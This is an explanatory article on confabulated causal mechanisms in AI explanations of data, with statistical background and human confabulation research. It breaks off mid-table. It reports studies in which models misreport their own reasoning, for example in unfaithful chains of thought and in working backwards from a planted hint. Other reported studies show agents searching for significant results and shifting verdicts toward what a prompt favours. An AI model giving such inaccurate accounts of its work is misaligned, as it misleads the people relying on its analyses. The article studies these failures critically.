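# Confabulated Mechanisms in AI Explanations of Trends and Data

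## What an explanation of a trend claims

A confabulated mechanism is a coherent causal explanation that a person or machine gives for data that do not support it, not necessarily with any intent to deceive. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can produce one when someone shows them a number that rose or fell and asks why. The model can give a cause and describe how it worked, much as a competent colleague would, even when the change was due to chance, nobody measured the supposed cause, or the model did not use the data.

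People now routinely ask models such questions. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents, language models that read files and write and run programs. Among economists, the share was 39%. Whether the answers deserve trust depends on what an explanation of a trend claims, which is more than its grammar suggests.

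### Four claims in one sentence

Take the sentence "sales fell because a competitor opened". Whoever says it asserts four things:

1. Description: sales did fall, by the stated amount and over the stated period.
2. Not chance: the fall is larger than the ordinary ups and downs of sales would produce.
3. Cause: the competitor's opening brought the fall about, so that without it sales would have held up better.
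4. Mechanism: a particular process led from the opening to the fall. Customers who would have bought from the old shop went to the new one.

Each claim assumes the ones above it and adds something to them. A shopkeeper can know that sales fell without knowing whether the fall was due to chance, or know that the competitor caused the fall without knowing how.

Description needs a correct reading of the data, which is the easiest of the four to supply, though "fell" leaves open whether the comparison is with last week or with the same week last year. In *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) cite the statement that ratings of low-budget horror films hardly depend on the budget, with a correlation of −0.1259. The figure depends on the cutoff for "low-budget", here a million dollars, which the statement leaves out. They also extracted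 2,398 question-and-answer pairs from published data articles and had a model write code to reproduce each answer from the article's own data. The code reproduced 1,420 of them. In most of the failures, the statement did not follow directly from the data, or someone had updated the files since.

The claim that a fall in sales is not due to chance needs a test. Sales vary from week to week even when nothing of interest has changed. Statisticians call this variation noise, and it would not recur if one collected the data again. A significance test calculates how often a deviation at least as large as the observed one would occur if there were only noise. That frequency is the p-value, and a result with a p-value of 0.05 or less is conventionally called statistically significant.

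*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value more fully, as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation holds. One of these assumptions is that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean there is a 4% probability that chance produced the result. The calculation assumes that chance alone was operating, so it cannot measure how likely that is. The American Statistical Association made the same point in 2016 in its six principles on p-values. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists these principles, along with a warning against business decisions that rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant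 results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the usual formula for the average effect of a treatment, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is the outcome with the treatment, Y(0) is the outcome for the same unit without it, and E is the average over the population of interest. For the shop, Y(1) is this month's sales with the competitor open, and Y(0) is what this month's sales would have been if the competitor had stayed away. The ledger records only Y(1). To estimate Y(0), an analyst needs a comparison, such as similar shops that gained no competitor. The comparison fails if there is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed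 cause and the effect and so makes them move together. For instance, a new bypass could attract the competitor to a site beside it and also take passing trade away from the old high street.

In *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018), Hernán, Hsu and Healy use the effect of smoking in pregnancy on infant mortality to show why data alone cannot settle such matters. Women who smoke differ from women who do not in alcohol consumption, diet and access to prenatal care, all of which affect infant mortality, so an analyst should adjust for these. Birthweight is also associated with both smoking and mortality, but smoking itself affects birthweight, and adjusting for it introduces a bias. Among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often, and a naive analyst would conclude that smoking protects them. The data alone do not show that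 an analyst should adjust for alcohol but not birthweight. That requires knowledge of how pregnancy works, so Hernán and colleagues conclude that no metric computed from the data can assess the accuracy of a causal estimate, even when the measurements are perfect. Random assignment removes most of the difficulty because it makes the groups alike on average whatever the causal structure, but competitors do not open at random.

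Even the direction of a difference can depend on a third factor. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) recounts a case from Canada in the 1970s. French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking ones in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces taken together (2.14 against 1.97). In Canada as a whole they had fewer (1.85 against 1.95), because most French-speaking families lived in Quebec, where families of both kinds were smaller. All of these figures are correct, but someone who saw only the national pair and attributed the difference to francophone culture would be mistaking an effect of where families lived for an effect of culture.

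Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto define a causal mechanism as the process through which a treatment affects an outcome. Evidence of cause is not evidence of mechanism, since a randomised trial can establish that a drug works while its mechanism stays unknown. Evidence of mechanism requires observing the steps in between, such as with loyalty-card records that show the old customers buying at the new shop. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), a paper on methods in psychology, describes three threats to inference about intermediate steps and warns that even experiments cannot overcome some of them.

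An account is a confabulated mechanism when it asserts one of the later claims without the evidence that claim needs. The word "confabulation" comes from research on people, who also give sincere reasons that have no basis. A confabulated account can be true. A speaker who says that a new competitor took the customers, with no evidence that one opened or took them, has confabulated even if both things happened. "Hallucination" is a more familiar and much broader term for any model output that is false or that its source does not support, including a wrong date or an invented book. A guess presented as a guess ("has a competitor opened nearby? that would be worth checking") is not confabulation, because it asserts nothing about the cause.

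### Region 14

Suppose a company sells a subscription in twenty regions. Each region averages 100 sign-ups a week, with a standard deviation (the typical distance between one week's figure and the average) of 10, and the regions vary independently. One week, Region 14 records 79 sign-ups, although nothing has changed in any region.

The description is correct, since 79 is 21 below the average, or 2.1 standard deviations. If weekly figures follow a normal distribution, a region's figure will be at least that far above or below its average in 3.6% of weeks. An analyst who tests Region 14 by itself will therefore report a statistically significant fall.

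But the manager singled out Region 14 after seeing that it was the lowest of twenty. In a week when nothing has happened, a single region stays within 2.1 standard deviations with probability 0.964, and all twenty do with probability 0.964^20, or about 0.48. So in about 52% of such weeks, at least one region deviates as far as Region 14 did. The lowest of the twenty averages about 81 sign-ups, so 79 is unremarkable for last place.

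This is called the multiple comparisons problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here that is 0.05 divided by 20, or 0.0025, so the analyst would call a region significant only if it recorded 69 or fewer, or 131 or more. The figure of 0.036 is correct for a region chosen before anyone looked at the data, but selecting the region afterwards is the breach of assumptions that Greenland and colleagues describe.

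Now the manager asks a language model why sign-ups fell in Region 14. The model might reply that a competitor opened in the region and fewer people enquired, although the sales team dealt with everyone who did. It might instead reply that enquiries held steady but the local team was short of staff and left about a fifth of them unanswered. Either explanation would produce the figure of 79, but they can't both be right because they disagree about whether enquiries fell. The spreadsheet records sign-ups but not enquiries, so it gives the manager no reason to prefer either one. Both explanations are false, but the manager will think about prices if they believe the first and hire if they believe the second.

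Whatever the manager does, the best forecast for Region 14 next week is 100. This is regression to the mean. When two values are imperfectly correlated, an extreme value of one tends to be paired with a less extreme value of the other. Shiffrin and colleagues write that scientists regularly give causal explanations for patterns that regression to the mean produces. Francis Galton found the classic case in height data in the 1880s. Tall parents have children who are on average shorter than themselves. The children's diet would not explain this pattern, because tall children also have parents who are on average shorter than themselves.

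Explanations of chance events can also affect later choices. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) had models write a lesson from a run in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. Fresh sessions of the same models were then shown the full reliability record. They chose the less reliable tool in 11.6% of cases when also given the lesson, and in 0.4% when given an irrelevant note instead. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent of one another.

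### How a model comes to answer

The manager might type the question into a chat window with no data attached, or with only two numbers pasted in. A model working from text alone composes its reply from the prompt and from what it learned in training. Its training text contains many reasons why sign-ups fall, but nothing about this company's Region 14. If the prompt includes the other nineteen figures, the model can do the arithmetic above, and if it doesn't, the model can ask for them. But the model can also produce a fluent answer without doing either.

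When a manager uploads a chart, the model has to read the values off the image before it can explain them. If it misreads them, its explanation starts from a wrong description of the data. The explanation also depends heavily on what the person who drew the chart left out. If the chart shows a dip in Region 14 alone, the model can't use it to compare that dip with the nineteen other regions.

The third arrangement is the AI analyst, a language model that writes and runs code on a dataset and reports conclusions, with little or no human help. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveys 45 such systems. They typically split a request into steps, write code for a step, run it, read the output or error message, and revise the plan. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), each analyst gets a hypothesis, the location of a dataset, and the quantity to estimate.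 It works with a Python session, a command line, and a file editor for at most an hour. It chooses how to clean the data, which variables to include, and which statistical method to use, then submits its code, a p-value, a verdict on whether the data support the hypothesis, and a prose report.

### What running code can secure

Code is most useful for describing data. A program that averages the right column gives the right average, and anyone can rerun it. Terms like "low-budget" are still ambiguous, but the code records which definition the analyst chose.

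Chance is harder to rule out. Code can run any test, but the analyst has to choose one that suits the data and accounts for how the result came to attention. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 425 hypothesis-testing tasks built from real data. GPT-5.4, a leading model of early 2026, reached the right conclusion on 92.9% of the easier tasks and 58.3% of the harder ones. On only 30.5% of the harder tasks did it both reach the right conclusion and report a p-value close to the reference. In one cancer genetics task, it noted that a few extreme points could distort the result but still ran an ordinary linear regression. The code ran without error, and the model reported an association that a rank-based test, which is less sensitive to such points, did not find.

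These tasks each involved a single hypothesis, so they leave out the Region 14 problem of many comparisons. Gunsilius and colleagues came closer to testing it by giving four recent agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asking for "one compelling, defensible finding". A sound test of a hypothesis fixed in advance would be significant about 5% of the time. The agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, depending on the model. The request encourages a search, and the figures don't measure how an agent behaves when someone names the test beforehand. But they show that a p-value from correctly executed code can be very weak evidence if the agent searched for a result first.

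When a model uses code to look for a cause, the code can compute a comparison without showing that it is the right one. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) had models write causal analyses of simulated data for which the researchers had a reference estimate. Of the 426 analyses that ran without error, 15.5% failed the check, either because the estimate was more than 50% off or because the output contained no usable estimate. With a stricter tolerance of 10%, the share rose to 27.2%. In an earlier trial task, all nine models produced working code, but models from two different companies gave the same wrong answer, 5.075 instead of the reference value of 1.428. Without the reference, their agreement would have looked like confirmation. A company that wants to know why its sales fell has no reference estimate to check against.

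An AI analyst cannot identify the mechanism behind a trend unless the dataset records the intermediate steps. If it had a log of enquiries for Region 14, it could rule out at least one of the two explanations with a few lines of code. Spending longer on the sign-up data alone would not help it choose between them.

A model writes the prose at the end of an analysis as it writes any other text. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) examined this prose separately from the calculations, in 20 independent runs each of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on a well-known question about immigration and social policy. It reports that when the prompt pressed for confirmation of the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's verdicts in favour rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates its code produced hardly changed.

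## Confabulation in people and in language models

Doctors used the word "confabulation" for a symptom of brain damage long before anyone applied it to software. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking, may say that she spent yesterday at the office when she has been in the hospital for a month. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) quotes a clinical definition in which the patient produces a false memory "without the intention of deceit".

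Clinicians call confabulation provoked when a patient gives a false account in answer to a question, and spontaneous when the patient volunteers it. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) applies the idea of provoked confabulation to false answers in general. One of its examples concerns Roth IRAs, a type of American retirement account. The false answer includes an invented flat 15% tax on withdrawals and invented compulsory payouts at 65, but all its terms come from financial regulation, so a reader who judged it by its vocabulary would find nothing wrong.

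The philosopher William Hirstein widened the concept in *Brain Fiction* (2005) to cover unfounded explanations as well as false memories. On his account, people confabulate when they make an ill-grounded claim, believe it and are confident of it. They do not know that it is ill-grounded, but they should. Healthy people can confabulate, even when their claim is true.

### People explaining their own choices

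The best-known example of such an explanation comes from a patient known as P.S. To treat his epilepsy, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. After this operation, a picture flashed to one side of a person's view reaches only the opposite hemisphere. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech.

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, who described the case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978), showed P.S. two pictures at once, a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. They then asked him to point to related pictures among several in front of him. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which goes with snow. When they asked why, P.S. said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

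P.S. could talk about the claw, and he could see that his left hand had chosen a shovel, but he could not talk about the snow. His answer linked the claw and the shovel, and he stated it as a fact rather than a guess. Gazzaniga later called the process behind such answers the "interpreter". The evidence comes from very few patients, all of whom had severe epilepsy before the surgery.

People with intact brains also misidentify the causes of their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

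In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. When asked for their reasons, the students said things like "My mother uses Tide". Nearly all could still recall nearly all the word pairs, so they had not just forgotten the cue.

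Participants also blamed things that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. The group's ratings were no lower than those of students who watched without the noise.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses using general theories about what causes what, not by observing their own thinking. In one study that supports this, some students read an extract from a novel and said how much a certain passage had added to its emotional impact. Others read the extract without the passage and predicted how much it would have added. The two groups gave very similar answers, and both were wrong, because the passage made no detectable difference. Reading the passage in context seems to have contributed little to the first group's account of its effect.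 General theories are often right, though, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that introspection concerns the process of deciding, whereas Nisbett and Wilson asked people in the stockings study about the causes of that process. This may rescue introspection, but it gives no reason to trust explanations of data, because "Why did sales fall?" is a question about a cause, and people in the stockings study failed to identify one.

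Another limit of the stockings study is that it shows an effect only across a group. Some people would have picked the rightmost pair anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect confabulation in individuals. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person to explain the choice.

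Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to at most 26%. Most people explained a choice they had not made, and some gave reasons that could not have applied to their original choice, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so the original preference had not always disappeared.

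Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between these explanations and explanations of genuine choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed but been afraid to say so. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists cited constantly but had not developed into a research programme. When the group later switched samples of jam and tea, tasters noticed no more than a third of the switches.

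### Models explaining their own reasoning

The closest parallel in a language model is its account of how it reached an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of steps estimated the sum, while another calculated from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

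The model's training text contains many descriptions of carrying the 1, but no description of the steps the researchers found. So, like "My mother uses Tide", the model's answer is a sensible account of how someone might arrive at the result, and it probably comes from general knowledge about how people do sums.

A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should treat this reasoning as an explanation without further checks. They count it as faithful only if the answer depends on the steps and the steps leave out no important cause. They also ask for sound reasoning, though they accept that a faithful record of bad reasoning would include its flaws.

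Much of their evidence comes from experiments that plant a cause for a model's answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions it. In one experiment they review, researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 picked up the pattern and often chose that position on new questions even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their written reasoning never mentioned position. Both the design and the result are close to those of the stockings study.

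In another case, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote a derivation that ended in 4. The researchers traced its internal steps and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

The size of the problem depends on the test and the model. Barez and colleagues cite one experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a planted answer about 39% of the time, and another in which it mentioned hints 59% of the time. In the second experiment, DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the same training in reasoning, mentioned them only 7% of the time. They also cite other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought might omit a hint and still describe much of the reasoning correctly.

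There is more reason to trust the written steps on hard problems, where a model may need to write down intermediate results to reach the answer. The text is then part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept this, and also that reading a chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour. But on easy questions, deleting a step may not change the answer. In their example, a model still answers that √144 is 12 after the line "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its explanation. They suggest that a model computes along many routes at once and that its text can follow only one of them.

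Their survey of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought suggests that many researchers assume the written reasoning reflects what the model computes. GPT-4o sorted the papers and classed 21.7% as relying on this assumption. The true share may be a good deal lower, because when a person classified 100 of the papers by hand, GPT-4o had put ten in this category that the person had not.

A model may also explain a choice it had not made until it answered. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes tests in which two models played a game with a secret choice. If nothing in the conversation had fixed the choice, the model had none to retrieve, and its later explanations followed whatever choice it eventually produced. When the conversation fixed a choice beforehand, the models recovered it in all 160 cases of one test. In a control that also supplied a reason, they recovered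 the reason. The models were therefore not forgetting earlier choices or reasons, and they explained choices fluently whether or not a reason had existed.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran the choice-blindness experiment on people and models. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies and then justified their preferences, but sometimes they were shown the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of these switches. Wu also asked fifteen models to choose between replies and then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called a reply unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after being told that it had preferred that reply.

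Most models did better than people, but they had the advantage that the conversation still contained their original choice and their reasons for it. When Wu had them state only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false statement rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often, while six still rejected it almost every time. Some models therefore relied on their earlier reasoning to detect the switch.

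### From reasons to data

The people in these experiments, and the models in most of them, misreported the causes of their own behaviour, whereas a model that explains a sales chart by saying a competitor took Region 14's customers is making a claim about customers. Even perfect knowledge of its own computations would not help it explain the chart, because the cause, if there is one, lies outside the model. A model can also misdescribe how it adds and still add correctly, so evidence that models misreport their reasoning does not show that they are wrong about data.

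The comparison with P.S. shows that a model can write a coherent causal account without access to the cause. P.S. could see an outcome and some context, but had no access to the snow scene. A model given a spreadsheet of sign-ups also has an outcome and some context, but no record of enquiries. Like P.S., it can fill the gap with a cause that fits. People's habit of seeing causes in random data is an even closer parallel, because it also involves explaining events in the world rather than one's own actions.

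*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested models' explanations of events outside themselves. The main model, Claude Opus 4.5, looked at measurements of a computer system, proposed a cause for the system's poor performance, chose a change, and saw the result. In one task, it tried to speed up programs by adjusting how a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, handled them. The model could see only indirect measurements, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast local memory. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time.

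In the other task, the model had to improve the training of a small neural network and could see the errors and other relevant quantities directly. Its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, but its changes helped only 60% of the time. The explanations looked equally orderly in both tasks, but Chacón Sartori required a fixed format for the reasoning and did not measure coherence separately, which weakens this evidence.

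The scoring is also limited because it counted an explanation as a match if the measurement it named moved as predicted, which can happen for other reasons. The tasks differed in more than what the model could see, including the number of available changes and how much good advice about each exists in the training text. In a side experiment on compilers that varied how much history the model saw, the average success rate of its changes peaked at 33%, far from the 72% in the main result. Chacón Sartori claims only that good explanations and good actions don't always occur together, and two tasks are enough to show that.

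One program in the study shows how hard it is to avoid unsupported mechanisms. The model's explanation was that its change would reduce cache misses (failures to find data in fast memory). The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. Chacón Sartori suggests that the gain probably came from better prefetching (loading data before the program needs it) or from executing more instructions at once, but the experiment measured neither.

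Participants in the face study explained switched choices as confidently as real ones, so neither they nor their listeners could have used confidence to tell the two apart. Chacón Sartori says that models likewise propose remedies with the same confidence whether or not they are likely to work, unlike a doctor who refers a patient to someone else when she knows she cannot treat the disease. Chacón Sartori's study did not measure confidence, however. A confident tone is still poor evidence that the data support an explanation, although models can also say that the data are insufficient.

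Other parts of the human cases, including some of Hirstein's conditions, fit models badly. Anyone with the spreadsheet can check that the model blaming a competitor for Region 14 makes a claim and that the claim is ill-grounded. It is much harder to tell whether the model believes the claim or is sincere. A sincere person usually holds to an opinion under mild pushback, but when Wu pressed models to abandon a choice they had really made, the median model gave way in 91.4% of trials. It is safer to define a confabulated mechanism by what the claim says and what supports it, without requiring a belief.

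Memory also plays a different role. Korsakoff patients have lost, or cannot reach, memories that a healthy person would have. The model never had any information about enquiries in Region 14, so it has nothing to recover. It can, however, reread anything in the conversation, while a patient cannot go back over the previous day's events in the same way.

Hirstein traces clinical confabulation to a gap in memory or perception combined with damage to the frontal parts of the brain that would normally reject a bad answer. Many people with severe amnesia say they can't remember instead of confabulating. A language model that fills a gap has no comparable damage and no healthy state to restore, so any checking has to come from its training or from the way people use it.

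*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) takes the analogy much further, claiming that the parallel between Korsakoff patients and models is formal, not metaphorical. On this view, both produce their accounts in one direction without going back to review them, and both need someone else to catch their errors. This describes a model answering from memory fairly well, but it does not fit most of the models in Wu's experiment, which corrected a false statement by consulting the earlier conversation. It also does not fit an AI analyst, which reads the output of its own code and revises its plan.

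### What to call it

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that in psychology "hallucination" means a false perception, such as hearing a voice when nobody has spoken. Sui and colleagues prefer "confabulation" because it does not imply that a model has senses. They add that it carries less stigma for people with mental illness, and that healthy people confabulate too. The first reason is the strongest for explanations of data, because a model can invent a competitor to explain a trend without misreading the chart, which would be something like an error of perception.

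In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation". They prefer "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which describes speech by someone who does not care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who cares and wants to hide it. They object to "confabulation" because it suggests that something unusual happens when a model gets things wrong. They argue that the same process produces true and false sentences and is not aimed at truth in either case.

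This objection has some force, since "confabulation" should cover unfounded explanations that happen to be true. Hirstein's sense of the word does, but the clinical sense does not. However, "bullshit" implies that the whole system is indifferent to the truth, which is hard to maintain for an AI analyst. On the easier tasks that Miao and colleagues set, GPT-5.4 usually reached the right conclusion by running tests on the data. Whatever goes on inside the model, its conclusions on those tasks depended on what was true. "Confabulation" can describe one unsupported explanation without implying anything about the rest of the analysis.

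"Confabulation" has no settled technical meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a confabulation only if the model keeps making it no matter how it is run. Errors that the model makes despite having the relevant information are "semantic illusions". By this definition, a competitor that a model invents to explain a trend would not be a confabulation if it disappeared when the prompt changed. The definition sorts errors by whether the model has the knowledge to avoid them, but the meaning relevant to explaining trends depends on whether the data support the claim.

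Sui and colleagues also object to the assumption that confabulation is only a defect. They trained a classifier to recognise stories on Reddit, then used it to score how story-like the replies were in three collections of dialogue, on a scale from 0 to 1. In all three, replies with unsupported content had a higher average score than truthful replies (0.620 against 0.518, 0.658 against 0.561, and 0.655 against 0.638). More story-like replies also tended to be more coherent. They argue that people use stories to make sense of incomplete information, and that a model's tendency to confabulate may be closely tied to its ability to write coherent narrative, so removing that tendency could damage the ability.

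The evidence for this is uneven. People wrote the replies in the first collection, and both people and older models wrote those in the second. ChatGPT produced all the hallucinated replies in the third, which shows by far the smallest difference. The link between story-likeness and coherence is statistically significant across more than 65,000 replies, but it is very weak, with a pseudo-R² of 0.004 (a rough measure of how much of the variation a statistical model captures). The link also does not by itself establish that hallucinated replies are more coherent than true ones.

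Their argument about value does not depend on those numbers. An invented account of Region 14 could be useful if it led the manager to look up the enquiries. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) allows for this use in a related field, where researchers ask models why people chose as they did. Wang would credit models with proposing hypotheses, and with predicting choices when the predictions are accurate. To count as an explanation, an account would also have to pass a test that a weaker system would fail, such as a system that predicts the choice and then writes a plausible reason for it.

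## Finding a pattern in random data

Nobody knows for certain why a real company's sales fell, so it is hard to prove a model's explanation wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating random data and asking a model to explain them. Such data contain no real effect and serve as a null control, which can also be used as a routine check on any analyst. If the model reports a pattern, it has either misread the data or mistaken a coincidence for a real effect. Researchers have tried this with lists of numbers, patients' records and sets of genes.

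### Random number series

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models 724 series of whole numbers and asked them to explain the regularity in each series in one sentence. The title comes from Francis Bacon's "idols of the tribe" (1620), errors common to all people, which include supposing more order in the world than there is. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reason at length before they answer, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 do not.

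Each request showed a series of five numbers. Of these series, 262 followed an exact rule: a constant step, a constant ratio, or steps that grew by a constant amount. Another 262 followed such a rule except that one number was off by one. A hundred series rose by random amounts, and the last hundred consisted of random numbers between 1 and 99.

The researchers counted a description as a success if it did not contradict the five numbers. It did not have to match the rule they had used, or even be precise enough to reproduce the series. The answer "random" also counted, except on the 262 exact series.

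All five models described every constant-step series correctly, but they succeeded on the random series only 26.8% of the time on average. The whole test was then repeated with one sentence added to the request, telling the models they could answer "random" if they found no significant regularity. Average success on the random series rose to 78.0%.

| Model | Success on random series, original request | Success with "random" allowed |
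|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |

The models still found real patterns when given the extra sentence. On series whose steps grew by a constant amount, where "random" was a wrong answer, average success rose from 85.4% to 88.4%.

Nearly regular series were harder. o3's explanation of 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 was that each number was eight more than the last, although the final step is seven. Even with the extra sentence, the models succeeded on only about half of the nearly regular series, and o3 and o4-mini did worse on them than on random ones. Some of the successes are also doubtful, because the researchers accepted "random" as o4-mini's answer for 59 of the 100 nearly regular series with growing steps, although a rule held for all but one number in each.

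### Contrived rules and false rules

One of the random series was 86, 24, 59, 48, 32. o3's explanation was that the numbers in odd positions fall by 27 each time and those in even positions rise by 24, which is contrived but true. For another series, 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, its explanation was that each number comes from reversing the digits of the one before and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. This works for the first step, since reversing 54 gives 45 and adding 29 gives 74. It fails at the second, where reversing 74 gives 47 and subtracting 29 gives 18, but the next number is 24.

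The odd-and-even rule describes its series correctly, but the fit is a coincidence. Three random numbers between 1 and 99 are equally spaced about once in 200 times, and any two numbers have some difference between them. This rule is therefore unlikely to fit any one series, but a model can try many rules, which is the multiple comparisons problem from Region 14. The models o3 and o4-mini also tried atomic numbers, tarot cards, the Bible and telephone country codes, without success. Under the odd-and-even rule, the next number would be 72, which a random draw produces one time in 99. The digit-reversing rule does not even describe the numbers given.

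Ishikawa and colleagues were generous to the models in one respect, because their figure of 26.8% counts contrived but true rules as successes. The models recognized random series as random in only 12.8% of their answers. They gave rules that fitted in another 14.0%, and rules the grader judged wrong in the remaining 73.2%.

This scoring also answers the mathematical objection that every series of five numbers has a rule, since some polynomial of degree four or less passes through any five points. An answer that gave the polynomial would have been scored as a success. For 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, a series from the pilot, the polynomial gives −68 as the next number, well outside the range of the random series. It needs five coefficients to reproduce five numbers, so its fit is not evidence of a pattern. GPT-4.1 instead gave the rule that the series alternates between adding 31 and subtracting 24,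 which would make the fourth number 40, not 25.

### Whether the experiment was fair

A more serious objection is that asking a model to "explain the regularity" implies that there is one. This wording seems to have caused most of the failures, since the extra sentence removed about 70% of them. But the wording can't be the whole explanation. It explains why a model would offer a contrived rule, but not why it would offer one that contradicts the numbers. Without the extra sentence, o3 still gave the right answer for 28 of the 100 random series. The sentence also didn't help Gemini, which gave wrong answers for 70% of the random series with it and 69% without it.

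The one-sentence limit may also have contributed. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, which had no room to test a rule before stating it, had the lowest scores under the original request. But o3 and o4-mini could test their rules first and still gave false ones for about half of the random series.

The grading is also questionable, because o3 graded all 3,620 answers under the original request, including its own. In the pilot, the researchers labelled 21 descriptions by hand, and o3 disagreed with them only once about whether a description was acceptable, when it rejected a contrived rule that was true. The pilot contained only three such rules for random series, so one mistake among them matters, and o3 may have rejected other true rules in the main experiment. Ishikawa and colleagues warn that the exact rates may be inaccurate. The large effect of the extra sentence is more certain, because it depends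 mainly on whether o3 could recognise an answer that said "random", as it did for all three such answers in the pilot.

When o3 graded its own 100 answers on random series, it accepted 52 and rejected 48. Of the 52 it accepted, 28 said that the series was random and 24 gave a rule. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 produced false patterns even when it recognised them as incorrect, but this goes further than the evidence. o3 did the grading in response to a separate request, which stated how the researchers had generated the series, and checking a rule against five numbers is much easier than finding one. The result shows that o3 could catch many of its own errors when asked to look for them, but not that it had noticed them while it was answering.

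### Treatments that make no difference

Much data analysis is about whether one thing goes with another, such as a drug with recovery. Psychologists study how people judge this with the contingency judgment task. A participant sees patients' records one at a time, each of which says whether the patient took a drug and whether the patient recovered. After 20 to 100 patients, the participant rates the drug's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). Suppose the records add up to this:

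| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 30 | 10 | 30/40 = 75% |
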